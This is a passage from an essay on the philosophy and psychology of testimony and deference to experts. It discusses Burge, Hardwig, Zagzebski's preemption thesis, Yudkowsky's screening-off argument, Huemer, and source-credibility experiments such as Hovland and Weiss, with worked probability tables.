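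Tyler Burge stated the default as a rule, the Acceptance Principle. Under this rule, you are entitled to accept what someone presents to you as true, if you understand it, unless you have stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) gives an everyday example in which a stranger tells you that she grew up in Spokane, that Spokane is in Washington State, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. Burge's rule entitles you to believe her even though you have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy.

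Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that reason is a guide to truth. The entitlement requires that your ability to understand and accept what people say is working properly and is reliable, though not infallible, in normal conditions. If the stranger happens to be lying, you are wrong but still entitled to your belief, like someone who sees an optical illusion. You keep the entitlement even among habitual liars, until you notice a reason for doubt.

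Graham accepts the rule but argues that Burge has not shown it follows from the nature of reason. Speakers may be reliable only because of contingent facts about how people live together. If so, trust that works well in your own community may mislead you elsewhere, even if Burge is right that you would be entitled to it.

A right to believe also leaves open how confident you should be. You would be very sure that the stranger is from Spokane, since people seldom lie about their home towns, but much less sure that a share the same stranger recommended was worth buying. Under the Acceptance Principle, you have the same right to believe both statements until you consider what you know about strangers and shares.

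### Ninety-nine physicists

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. He argues that a layperson may rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she can't do the research, judge it, or understand it. If people needed their own evidence to believe something rationally, they would become less rational as their culture learned more.

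Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of high-energy light produced a type of short-lived particle. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory in light of the result, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

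If people can know only what they have the evidence for themselves, then nobody knows the result. Hardwig finds that unattractive, since much of science would not count as knowledge. He says that either a person can know something "vicariously", through others who have the evidence, or the community knows it although no single member does.

He concludes that it is sometimes rational for laypeople to refuse to think for themselves. A patient may raise an objection, but she should let the doctor judge whether it is good. Asking a second doctor about the first only extends her dependence. She may refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and these faults matter more to her than to another expert, who could test the argument itself. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on some non-rational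 basis. In a later paper Hardwig called such trust at least partly blind, and Goldman replied with his five kinds of evidence.

The physics paper is a decisive case against requiring everyone to have evidence for the claim itself. It is a much weaker objection to the evidence-first view, which requires evidence about the source. Hardwig's own formula requires that too, since the layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. A physicist on the team has some evidence of this kind, because she knows how her colleagues trained and what would happen to anyone who invented data. She trusts them blindly only about the particular measurements she did not see them make.

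### Staying alert

The anonymous blogger and the aliens' notebook are difficult cases for defenders of default trust, so some add a condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson require that the hearer also watch for reasons to doubt, so that she would notice any that existed.

Suppose the woman from Spokane had contradicted herself, or had turned out to be selling land there. If you would have noticed and become wary, you meet the condition. A reader of the notebook does not meet it, because she has no idea what a joke, a story or a grammar exercise would look like among aliens, and so could not tell if something were wrong. Some readers of the blogger meet it and others do not, since some people know the signs of an unreliable website and others would believe whatever it said.

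This deals with both cases, but staying alert takes background knowledge of people and situations, the same knowledge Tim Kenyon used to defend the evidence-first view against the example of the stranger giving directions. The two views now differ mainly in what they require of a hearer. The alert hearer needs a skill, but she doesn't have to be able to give a reason for believing a speaker who seems all right. This fits a child who has stopped believing her brother after three tricks but could not explain why she believes her mother.

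The condition also exposes default trust to an objection that critics first raised against its rival. If people are as poor at spotting liars as Michaelian says, requiring them to watch for signs of lying will not protect them much. They may be better at noticing when a speaker stands to gain from being believed.

### Replacing your own reasons

None of this settles what you should do when an expert contradicts an opinion you already hold. Linda Zagzebski gave a radical answer in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. You still remember your old reasons but no longer use them to decide what to believe.

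Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She is aware of her hurry and the price of a ticket, but she does not weigh either against the law.

*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) holds that authority over belief differs too much from legal authority for Raz's arguments to carry over, and that preemption makes people closed-minded towards themselves. One difference is the need for coordination. Traffic lights work only if drivers obey them even when the road looks empty, because drivers need to coordinate, but people who want to know whether a thyroid is failing don't need to believe the same thing.

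Raz also offered an argument that does not depend on coordination, and Zagzebski relies on it. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some range of questions, and you make up your own mind first and then give its answer some extra weight. When that weight leads you to side with the authority, you will be wrong as often as it is, but when you still side with yourself, you will be wrong as often as before. So you can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace yours every time.

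Zagzebski supports this track-record argument with experiments in which rats outdid people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right on 62.5% of flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats come to predict green every time and are right on 75%.

### Weighing against replacing

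The rival position is the total evidence view, on which an expert's verdict is a strong reason that you weigh with your other reasons. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger reject preemption in favour of something like this view.

Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70%. You start each question with no leaning either way, and your errors are independent of the expert's. The expert's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90/10), and yours has one of about 2.3 (70/30). If you agree, multiplying the ratios gives 21, so your shared answer is about 95% likely to be right. If you disagree, dividing 9 by 2.3 gives about 3.9, so the expert's answer is 79% likely to be right.

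| Out of 100 questions | How many | Expert right | Confidence in the expert's answer, weighing everything | Confidence with preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and the expert agree | 66 | 63 | 95% | 90% |
| You and the expert disagree | 34 | 27 | 79% | 90% |

With both methods, you adopt the expert's answer every time and get 90 questions out of 100 right. The track-record argument therefore gives no reason to prefer preemption. It shows that you should follow the better judge, and Lackey points out that you can do that while keeping all your reasons, if the expert's word outweighs them. The rats likewise did well by always choosing green, whether or not they discarded their other reasons.

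The difference is that preemption gives 90% confidence on every question, which is correct on average but too low when you and the expert agree and too high when you disagree. This matters if you can check some of the answers. Seven of the expert's ten mistakes are among the 34 questions on which you disagreed, so a second opinion is most useful there, but you can't tell which questions those are if you have set your own view aside.

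People who weigh an expert's judgment against their own may overestimate their own. If you are right 70% of the time but believe you are right 80% of the time, you will still follow an expert who is right 90% of the time, though when you disagree you will put the chance that he is right at 69% when it is actually 79%. If you believe you are right 95% of the time, you will side with yourself in every disagreement and be right 70% of the time instead of 90%. Raz's warning is about people like this, who would do much better under a strict rule of deference.

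Lackey thinks that some rules work better than strict deference, such as following the authority unless you are certain that it is wrong. Whether this rule does depends on how often you are right when you feel certain. Suppose you feel certain about a fifth of the questions and are right on 98% of those and 63% of the rest, or 70% overall. If the expert is right 90% of the time on both kinds, strict deference gives you a score of 90%, and overruling him where you feel certain raises it to almost 92%. But if you are right only 70% of the time even when you feel certain, overruling him lowers your score to 86%. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* cites psychological research by David Dunning and Justin Kruger suggesting that incompetent people are poor at noticing their incompetence, so a layperson has some reason to fear that her certainty is unreliable.

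### What the expert has already counted

The example assumed that your errors were independent of the expert's, but the best argument for preemption applies when they are not. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that learning what an authority believes gives a layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. They compare this to an undercutting defeater, a fact that removes the support some evidence seemed to give a conclusion. If some objects look red to you and you learn that a red lamp is shining on them, you can no longer tell their colour by looking.

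Grundmann gives the example of Sara, a pupil whose teacher tells her that, according to Einstein, it is not simply true or false that two events happen at the same time. To Sara, everyday experience seems to refute this. But Einstein had that experience too, and had already taken it into account. If Sara trusts his claim less because of it, she counts the same evidence twice, and she interprets it less well than he did.

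Sara's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, like a source that merely repeats another, so it should not change her confidence in Einstein. In such cases the two views give the same number, because someone who carefully weighs all the evidence doesn't count any of it twice.

Two people can share the same evidence and still make mistakes independently. Grundmann discusses a case in which five friends have a restaurant bill of €242 and Paul, who is good at mental arithmetic, announces that each of them owes €450. Grundmann lets the others reject this because a share cannot be larger than the whole, which is a point of logic, but he does not let them appeal to their own sums. Yet if one of them has divided 242 by 5 and got about 48, that is good evidence that Paul has made a mistake, because they did the sum separately even though they used the same bill.

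He answers that once an expert's verdict has undercut some evidence, that evidence can never show that the expert slipped, just as no number of vivid red impressions can show that the lamp isn't red. But a red lamp makes things look red whatever colour they are, whereas Paul's talent doesn't make your sum come to 48 whatever the right answer is. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also use a formal argument to conclude that preemption is false, given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

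Jäger raises a similar difficulty about agreement in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose you have good reasons for being 95% sure of something, and then learn that an expert who is right 90% of the time agrees with you. If his word replaces your reasons, hearing him agree should make you less sure. Grundmann replies that it is always safer to rely on the expert, because a layperson may have reached the right answer by accident. That is a reason to trust the expert more than yourself, but it doesn't explain why your own reasons should add nothing.

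Sometimes a layperson knows something that the expert has not considered. Grundmann therefore restricts preemption to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on reasons from outside his field, or that the same evidence rationally permits different answers. Suppose the thyroid patient notices that the date of birth on the laboratory sheet is not hers. The doctor's 90% record comes from patients whose sheets were their own, so she can no longer apply it to herself, and her confidence should fall back towards what it was before the test. She can see this without any medical knowledge. She should also tell the doctor, who may know that the clinic mistyped the date and that the sample number is correct.

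### The trusted pastor

Lackey's best-known objection concerns a woman who regards her pastor as an authority on morality. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it is rational for her to believe him, whatever she knows about women.

Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answered that you may stop treating him as an authority, because you trust your belief that the prescription is absurd more than your judgement that he is an authority. Lackey objects that this still weighs the doctor's word against what you already know. Grundmann, who defends preemption, also thinks Zagzebski's answer fails, because if the doctor's word leaves your own reasons with no weight, you cannot use them against him.

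Grundmann proposes that an expert's verdict replaces only those of your reasons that fall within the expert's field. You may still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and above all what you know about other people's opinions. For example, you would probably have heard if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Even laypeople's opinions can count. Grundmann imagines 1,000 people who each do a calculation independently, are each right slightly more than half the time, and all get the same answer. They outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 55 independent people who were each right 51% of the time would be enough if they all agreed.

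Most people who heard the pastor would know that many moral thinkers disagree with him. But a woman in an isolated community might not know this, and Grundmann accepts that she should then believe the pastor, saying that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

That is a lot to accept, and Grundmann may not have to. The woman has known women all her life, and the pastor may never have considered what she has seen, so Grundmann's own restriction could let her keep her reasons. She may also have been wrong to take the pastor for an authority in the first place. She cannot check his moral judgements as people in Santa Fe can check an eclipse, and the neighbours who vouch for him may have learned their standards from him. In Lackey's separate version of this problem, someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their beliefs will survive her own careful reflection, because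 they taught her how to reflect. The pastor example therefore gives as much reason to be careful in recognising authorities as in deferring to them afterwards.

Grundmann adds that people who rejected every absurd-sounding claim would reject many true ones. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show has a car behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car and offers you the chance to switch. About 85% of people keep their first door, thinking that switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Expert claims are especially likely to sound absurd, since experts are the people who find out that common beliefs are false. This is a good reason to give little weight to the feeling of absurdity when an expert speaks, but a weigher can still give it some.

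### Experts as advisors

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors, who offer reasons, answer questions and take the listener's concerns seriously. Jurors already do this when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then decide for themselves. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist named Matilda is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient. She knows the diagnosis is true but could not answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert should not make a flat statement on that basis.

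Matilda's patient has reason to complain, though not because the diagnosis is less likely to be right. The same distinction is a problem for Lackey's further suggestion that, when experts disagree and we cannot tell who is more reliable, we can still judge who explains things better and listens more carefully. We can, but a charming quack may do well on both counts, as Goldman and Grundmann warned about polished debaters. A good manner is a reason to choose one doctor over another when both are equally likely to be right. Jäger's alternative to preemption, in which an authority helps you see how your own reasons fit into the larger picture, also offers better understanding more than a better chance of being right.

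Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what we would still owe to people who know more than we do if the preemption thesis were false, given that some of them will abuse their position. A modest answer, suggested by the example with the 90% expert, is that when you have no special information on a question, you should adopt the expert's verdict even if you disagree. You should still keep your own opinion, because you can use the disagreement to decide where to ask for a second one.

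## The view that arguments matter more than who makes them

On the argument-first view, someone who knows an expert's reasons and can follow them learns little more from the fact that the expert accepts them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argued for this view in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and thinks it 90% likely to be true. He hears an equally surprising claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, and thinks it 10% likely. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument has large gaps. Both say they have given the best argument they can. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

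Suppose Barry and Charles now produce full technical arguments that are equally good, and their references check out. Barry keeps at most a slight advantage over Charles. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David keeps a large advantage over Ernie. This suggests that authority and argument do not count equally, although they have seemed to so far.

### How screening off works

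Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it is on, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Nothing else makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change this, because the time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night, which means that once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is slippery.

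He argues that truth affects expert belief through a similar chain:

truth → good argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept the claims. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, which is in turn a sign that the claim is true. If you have already seen the argument, you no longer need the expert's belief as a sign of it. In symbols, where P means probability and the upright line means "given":

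P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Suppose half of 200 claims are true. A good argument exists for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. An expert believes 90% of the claims that have a good argument and 10% of those that don't.

| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, expert believes | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Good argument, expert does not believe | 8 | 2 | 80% |
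| No good argument, expert believes | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| No good argument, expert does not believe | 18 | 72 | 20% |

The expert believes 100 claims, of which 74 are true, so someone who knows only that the expert believes a claim should be 74% confident in it. Someone who sees for certain that the argument for the claim is good should be 80% confident, whatever the expert thinks. The same applies to bad arguments. If Ernie has no better argument than the one he gave, a physics degree does not make his claim more likely to be true.

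Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives the example of a department meeting that you believe is tomorrow because the head of department said so in an email. Then you learn that a trusted colleague is confident it is today. You should become less sure, because he has probably seen something you haven't, such as a correction. But once you know that his evidence strongly supports a meeting today, his confidence gives you no further reason to believe the meeting is today.

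Roche also shows that a sign of evidence for a claim is not always itself evidence for the claim. Suppose John has seen a card drawn from an ordinary pack, and you learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that he has seen the ace of spades, which would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance of an ace is still one in thirteen, because you have also ruled out the two red aces. So a sign that a good argument exists for a claim may not make the claim more likely.

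In a second essay, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky extends the principle to any evidence closer to the question. Lord Kelvin, an eminent physicist, had far more authority than the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics. Anyone who could follow the brothers' calculations had less reason to rely on Kelvin's authority, and anyone who watched their plane fly could ignore it. Goldman's novice studies experts' credentials and interests because he can't get any closer to the question. Yudkowsky accepts that people are often in this position because they lack time, background knowledge or access to the calculations.

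### Where authority still counts

The equality holds only if the truth affects the expert's belief solely through the argument the hearer has seen. Yudkowsky concedes that this is never quite true. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a less knowledgeable speaker considered won't tell you what that speaker missed.

The table contains 100 claims with good arguments, 20 of them false. Suppose the arguments leave out decisive evidence against 15 of those 20, and specialists know of it. A specialist who accepts all the claims except those 15 will be right about 80 of the 85 she accepts, or 94%. If a newcomer presents one of the 100 arguments, you should be 80% confident in its conclusion. Learning that the specialist accepts it too should raise your confidence to 94%, and learning that she rejects it should lead you to drop the claim.

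A person who discovers a seemingly decisive argument should therefore ask whether the experts already know it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics course why a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of work. Yet 38 economic experts polled in the United States were about evenly split on whether it would, and leaned towards supporting a minimum wage overall. They all knew the introductory argument, so they presumably also knew something that the student did not.

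Yudkowsky also concedes that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that someone else needed thirty years to acquire. He says people should trust a statement about probability slightly more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than if it comes from him. But he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". Algebra suits his view unusually well because a reader can check each line separately, and whether a line is correct doesn't depend on what else the author knew.

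The strength of an argument is also a matter of degree. In Roche's example, if you know only that your colleague's evidence falls short of strong support, his confidence should still move you a little toward his conclusion, because his evidence probably comes close. To ignore an expert completely, you would need to know how good her argument is, not just whether it is good enough.

### Hearers who misjudge arguments

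As Yudkowsky says, if Arthur can't understand the technical arguments, they are only impressive noises to him. But most hearers can understand an argument in part. The next table uses the same 200 claims and varies how often the hearer correctly judges whether an argument is good. It assumes her mistakes are independent of the expert's.

| How often the hearer judges arguments correctly | She finds it good and doesn't know the expert's view | She finds it good and the expert believes the claim | She finds it bad and the expert believes the claim |
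|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| 60% | 56% | 76% | 71% |
| 75% | 65% | 78% | 65% |
| 90% (as good as the expert) | 74% | 79% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Yudkowsky's equality applies in the bottom row, where the hearer sees for certain whether the argument is good. A novice who is right about arguments 60% of the time should be only 56% confident in a claim when she finds the argument for it good. If she knows only that the expert believes the claim, she should be 74% confident. Her confidence should rise to 76% if she also finds the argument good, and fall to 71% if she finds it bad. Once she knows what the expert believes, her own judgement should therefore change her confidence by only two or three percentage points.

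The thyroid patient may feel that she has followed her doctor's argument perfectly. She can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but she relies on the laboratory for her hormone level and on the doctor for what it means. A quack could give her an equally clear argument with a false first premise, so feeling that she has followed an argument is a poor guide to which row she is in.

### Huemer's case against thinking it through

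The philosopher Michael Huemer asks in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) how an ordinary person should form a view on a public controversy such as gun control. She could adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgement, or assess the arguments without regard to who accepts them. Textbooks recommend the third approach, which they call critical thinking. Huemer points out that few people would give this advice to a friend with chronic stomach pains.

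Huemer compares two instruments for measuring the same thing, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you could use only one, you would choose the more accurate one, even if the other were your own eyes. Suppose the experts agree on an issue. If you think it through and come to agree with them, you are no more likely to be right than if you had accepted their view without doing so. If you come to disagree, the mistake is probably yours, and if you can't decide, you have probably missed a true belief. When the experts are divided, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because if they couldn't settle the question, you probably can't either.

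Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, groups Huemer with Zagzebski and Grundmann, who hold that an expert's word screens off the hearer's own reasons. This reverses Yudkowsky's principle. Lewis makes the same point by noting that once you have read an atomic clock, a sundial adds practically nothing to your knowledge of the time. The two principles are compatible because they apply to different hearers. A hearer can ignore the expert if she sees clearly how good the argument is, but she can almost ignore her own impression if she sees this much less clearly than the expert does.

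One compromise is to use both, which the table suggests would always help a little. Huemer replies, as Raz does, that real people give their own impressions too much weight. An overconfident novice in the 60% row who sides with herself in every disagreement will judge 56% of the claims correctly, instead of 74%.

Huemer also imagines a sincere student who has passed a critical thinking course. The student tells you that he has studied ethics thoroughly and concluded that moral statements do not express beliefs. You would hardly adopt this view on his word. Huemer asks why the student should be persuaded by his own careful study if it is too unreliable to persuade you.

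The student relies on his own judgement to assess the arguments, and that judgement is no more reliable because it is his. This answers the argument-first reply that he has seen the arguments and you have only his report. If he judges arguments correctly 60% of the time, finding one good should make him 56% confident, and his report should make you equally confident. He is entitled to more confidence only if he knows something further, for instance that this argument was short and he checked every step.

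Huemer's advice to defer to experts seems to undermine itself, since he accepts that most experts on reasoning favour critical thinking. He replies that he is addressing those experts, who can't settle the question by polling themselves. That is a fair answer, but it means somebody has to assess arguments on their merits before anyone else can defer.

He allows other exceptions. Nobody can look up the expert consensus on most personal decisions. A layperson may also do better than experts who are too biased to weigh the arguments properly, or who haven't tried to. But she needs a reason to think the experts are worse in this respect than people like her, and knowing that experts can be biased isn't enough.

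The economist David Friedman thinks such exceptions are common. In *me vs huemer*, he argues that public controversies usually extend beyond any one expert's field. A climatologist can predict temperatures, but how much warming will harm people is partly a question of economics. Huemer agrees that climate scientists are not experts on the human impact, and Worsnip notes that they have no special expertise on what we owe to future generations. This is a good reason to divide a question into parts before deferring to experts.

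Friedman also thinks people can often spot a bad argument without technical knowledge. If someone cites high murder rates in US states with the death penalty as proof that it doesn't deter murder, a careful reader will ask whether high murder rates led those states to adopt it. Friedman would ignore that person's conclusion and judge by the arguments that remain. But people make bad arguments for true claims too, and the remaining arguments are the ones a layperson finds hardest to judge.

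Huemer replied that Friedman should think such issues through for himself, but that most people who tried would get them wrong. Each reader then has to decide whether she is more like Friedman or like most people, and an overconfident novice would get that wrong too.

### Arguments too clever to judge

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he wrote in 2013 and later republished on his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes finding out that he was in the top row of the table. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Velikovsky's arguments seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, the replies to the rebuttals, and several more rounds after that.

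Alexander escaped by reading other cranks, who also seemed to have overwhelming evidence but whose theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood can't preserve the memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories each seem proven, at least four of the proofs are bad. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant argument against the professors' view, he will admit that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

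If false arguments in a field seem as convincing to someone as true ones, then finding one convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his beliefs. He can therefore reasonably ignore good and bad arguments alike, although this may look closed-minded and the good ones would be strong evidence to someone who could recognise them.

The weakness of this policy is that it protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander notes that in some circles, the belief that astrology doesn't work would sound weird. Someone raised in one of them who refuses to listen to weird arguments will keep believing in astrology. Alexander did better because he had a sound idea of whom to trust about archaeology, which he could not have learned from the arguments about Velikovsky.

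When Alexander first posted the essay, one reader replied that judging ideas for yourself is not so hard. She said she is not a biologist but can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and that she had found arithmetic errors in a popular author's books without being an expert on fitness. Another reader suggested testing arguments against reality. Alexander answered that this is the hard part, because people can interpret the evidence on disputed questions in several ways, depending on which studies they believe. He agreed that questions with easy tests are the least vulnerable to cranks.

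They are probably both right, but about different arguments. Checking a sum or a sample size can show that an argument fails. But an argument that passes such checks may still leave out the evidence that would refute it, and a reader who hasn't studied ancient history has little chance of noticing.

### When to judge the argument yourself

Yudkowsky is right about arguments you can check step by step and whose conclusions don't depend on anything left out. Paul's friends, for example, can divide the restaurant bill themselves and ignore his reputation for arithmetic. Huemer is right when the answer depends on weighing a large body of evidence that experts know much better than you do. You might follow every sentence of an article on whether the climate is warming without learning how well its author chose the evidence.

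Alexander's experience suggests a test for the cases in between, which is to read the best arguments for two incompatible claims, each before seeing any rebuttal. If both persuade you, your judgement on that subject is not yet very reliable. The test is rough, since someone who passes may have been lucky or already biased towards the right side. Experiments on whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones provide better evidence about people in general.

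Even when deferring is best for each individual, it would be bad if everyone did it. An expert's belief is evidence only because experts respond to good arguments. If they all copied one another, they would believe a claim just as often whether the argument for it was good or bad, so their belief would no longer be evidence that it was true. Friedman adds that if the public always deferred, partisans would have more reason to control who counts as an expert. Dellsén objects that positions like Huemer's don't explain why people evolved to think things through for themselves. The benefit to the group may be part of the explanation. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, and Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, also see value in thinking for oneself even when it isn't the most reliable way to reach the answer.

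Lewis therefore suggests keeping two levels of confidence, one based on your own assessment of the arguments and one that also takes other people's views into account. Lewis recommends acting on the second but usually telling others the first. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie are equally good judges, and their own assessments of a claim are 80%, 40% and 40%. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice first averages her view with Adam's and reports 60%, Charlie will get an average of 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

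## How people actually weigh sources

The evidence-first view requires hearers to keep track of who is reliable. The default-trust view requires less, though some of its defenders still think hearers should notice when something is wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have been testing whether people do either.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles. These were about whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. The submarine article was the same for everyone, but some students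 saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five days earlier, in a seemingly unrelated opinion survey, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

The experimenters wrote two versions of each article, with much the same facts but opposite conclusions. They attributed each version to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*, for others. Their main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Opinions moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (shifts towards it minus shifts away) when the source was trusted, and 6.6% when it was distrusted. The students learned the facts almost equally well from both, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly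 for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

The name still mattered when the students had the whole article in front of them, which is awkward for the argument-first view. Their reliance on it was partly reasonable, since an article's facts are themselves testimony and a propagandist may leave out whatever doesn't suit him. But Hovland and Weiss also asked whether the facts in the article justified its conclusion, which shouldn't depend on who wrote it. Among students who already agreed with the conclusion, 72% said yes when the article carried a trusted name and 51% when it carried a distrusted one. Among the other students, the figures were 50% and 37%. Both the name and the reader's own opinion seem to have affected how readers judged the argument.

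The effect also varied by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net shift of 36% and *Pravda*'s none, but a movie-gossip columnist moved opinion about cinemas slightly more than *Fortune* magazine did. With about 30 students on each side, the columnist's slight lead may be chance, or the students may have thought a gossip columnist knew something about cinemas.

Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made the articles more persuasive or *Pravda*'s had made them less so. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, combined the results of 72 sets of data from experiments in this tradition. Messages from trusted sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source attached. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people took an unnamed source to be credible.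 If so, Reid was right that people start by trusting. But these readers had some reason to trust the text, since a researcher or lecturer had handed it to them.

### What remains after a few weeks

Hovland and Weiss gave the same questionnaire again four weeks later, without warning.

| | Trusted names | Distrusted names |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change just after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
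| Net opinion change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Quiz answers right just after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Quiz answers right after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

A trusted name can lose its advantage over time. During the Second World War, Hovland and two colleagues found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on American soldiers' opinions nine weeks after the showing than five days after it. They called this the sleeper effect, and attributed it to people remembering an argument but forgetting the dubious person who made it, and so losing their reason to reject it.

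However, Yale students who had disagreed with an article from a source they distrusted could still name the source 55% of the time after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed a weaker explanation than complete forgetting. A student may still know that she read something by *Pravda*, but no longer think of *Pravda* when someone asks her about submarines.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, call the effect notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. In their own long series of experiments, it appeared mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message rather than before. They concluded that the message and the warning about its source act like two opposing messages, and that whichever comes second fades faster. A warning that comes after the message therefore wears off before the message does.

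The meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín measures changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions in a group vary. People who had read a message from a distrusted source, or one with a disclaimer, moved towards it over time by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had read no message moved by the same amount, so on average the distrusted messages gained nothing beyond what the passage of time would explain. Trusted messages lost 0.21, which is the main reason the gap between the two kinds of source narrowed.

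A distrusted message is more likely to make a real gain when it is persuasive in itself and the warning is strong enough to cancel its effect at first. The gain is also larger when people are able and motivated to think about the message, and when the warning comes after it. Someone who reads a convincing article and then finds out who paid for it is in roughly this position. The evidence for these conditions is weaker than 72 data sets would suggest, because the typical experiment had only 27 people in the group with the distrusted source, too few to detect a small effect.

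Newer research on labels has found similar results. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims as less credible when the claims were labeled as coming from an advertisement rather than a trustworthy source. The label made much less difference in a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* likewise finds that warnings on fake news help briefly, but people's political bias returns with time.

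Forgetting is a problem for any view that makes belief depend on the source. The thyroid patient may rightly dismiss a seaweed seller's claim that seaweed can replace her tablets. A month later, she may vaguely remember reading that it can, but forget who said so and that she dismissed it.

Reminding people of the source can restore its influence. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland repeated this kind of experiment but reminded some people of the source just before the second questionnaire. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) gives the results in standard deviations. The trusted source began with an advantage of 0.35 in both groups. Three weeks later, this had shrunk to 0.02 without a reminder and grown to 0.75 with one. So it is worth recording where a claim came from and checking that record before acting on the claim.

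### When the source matters most

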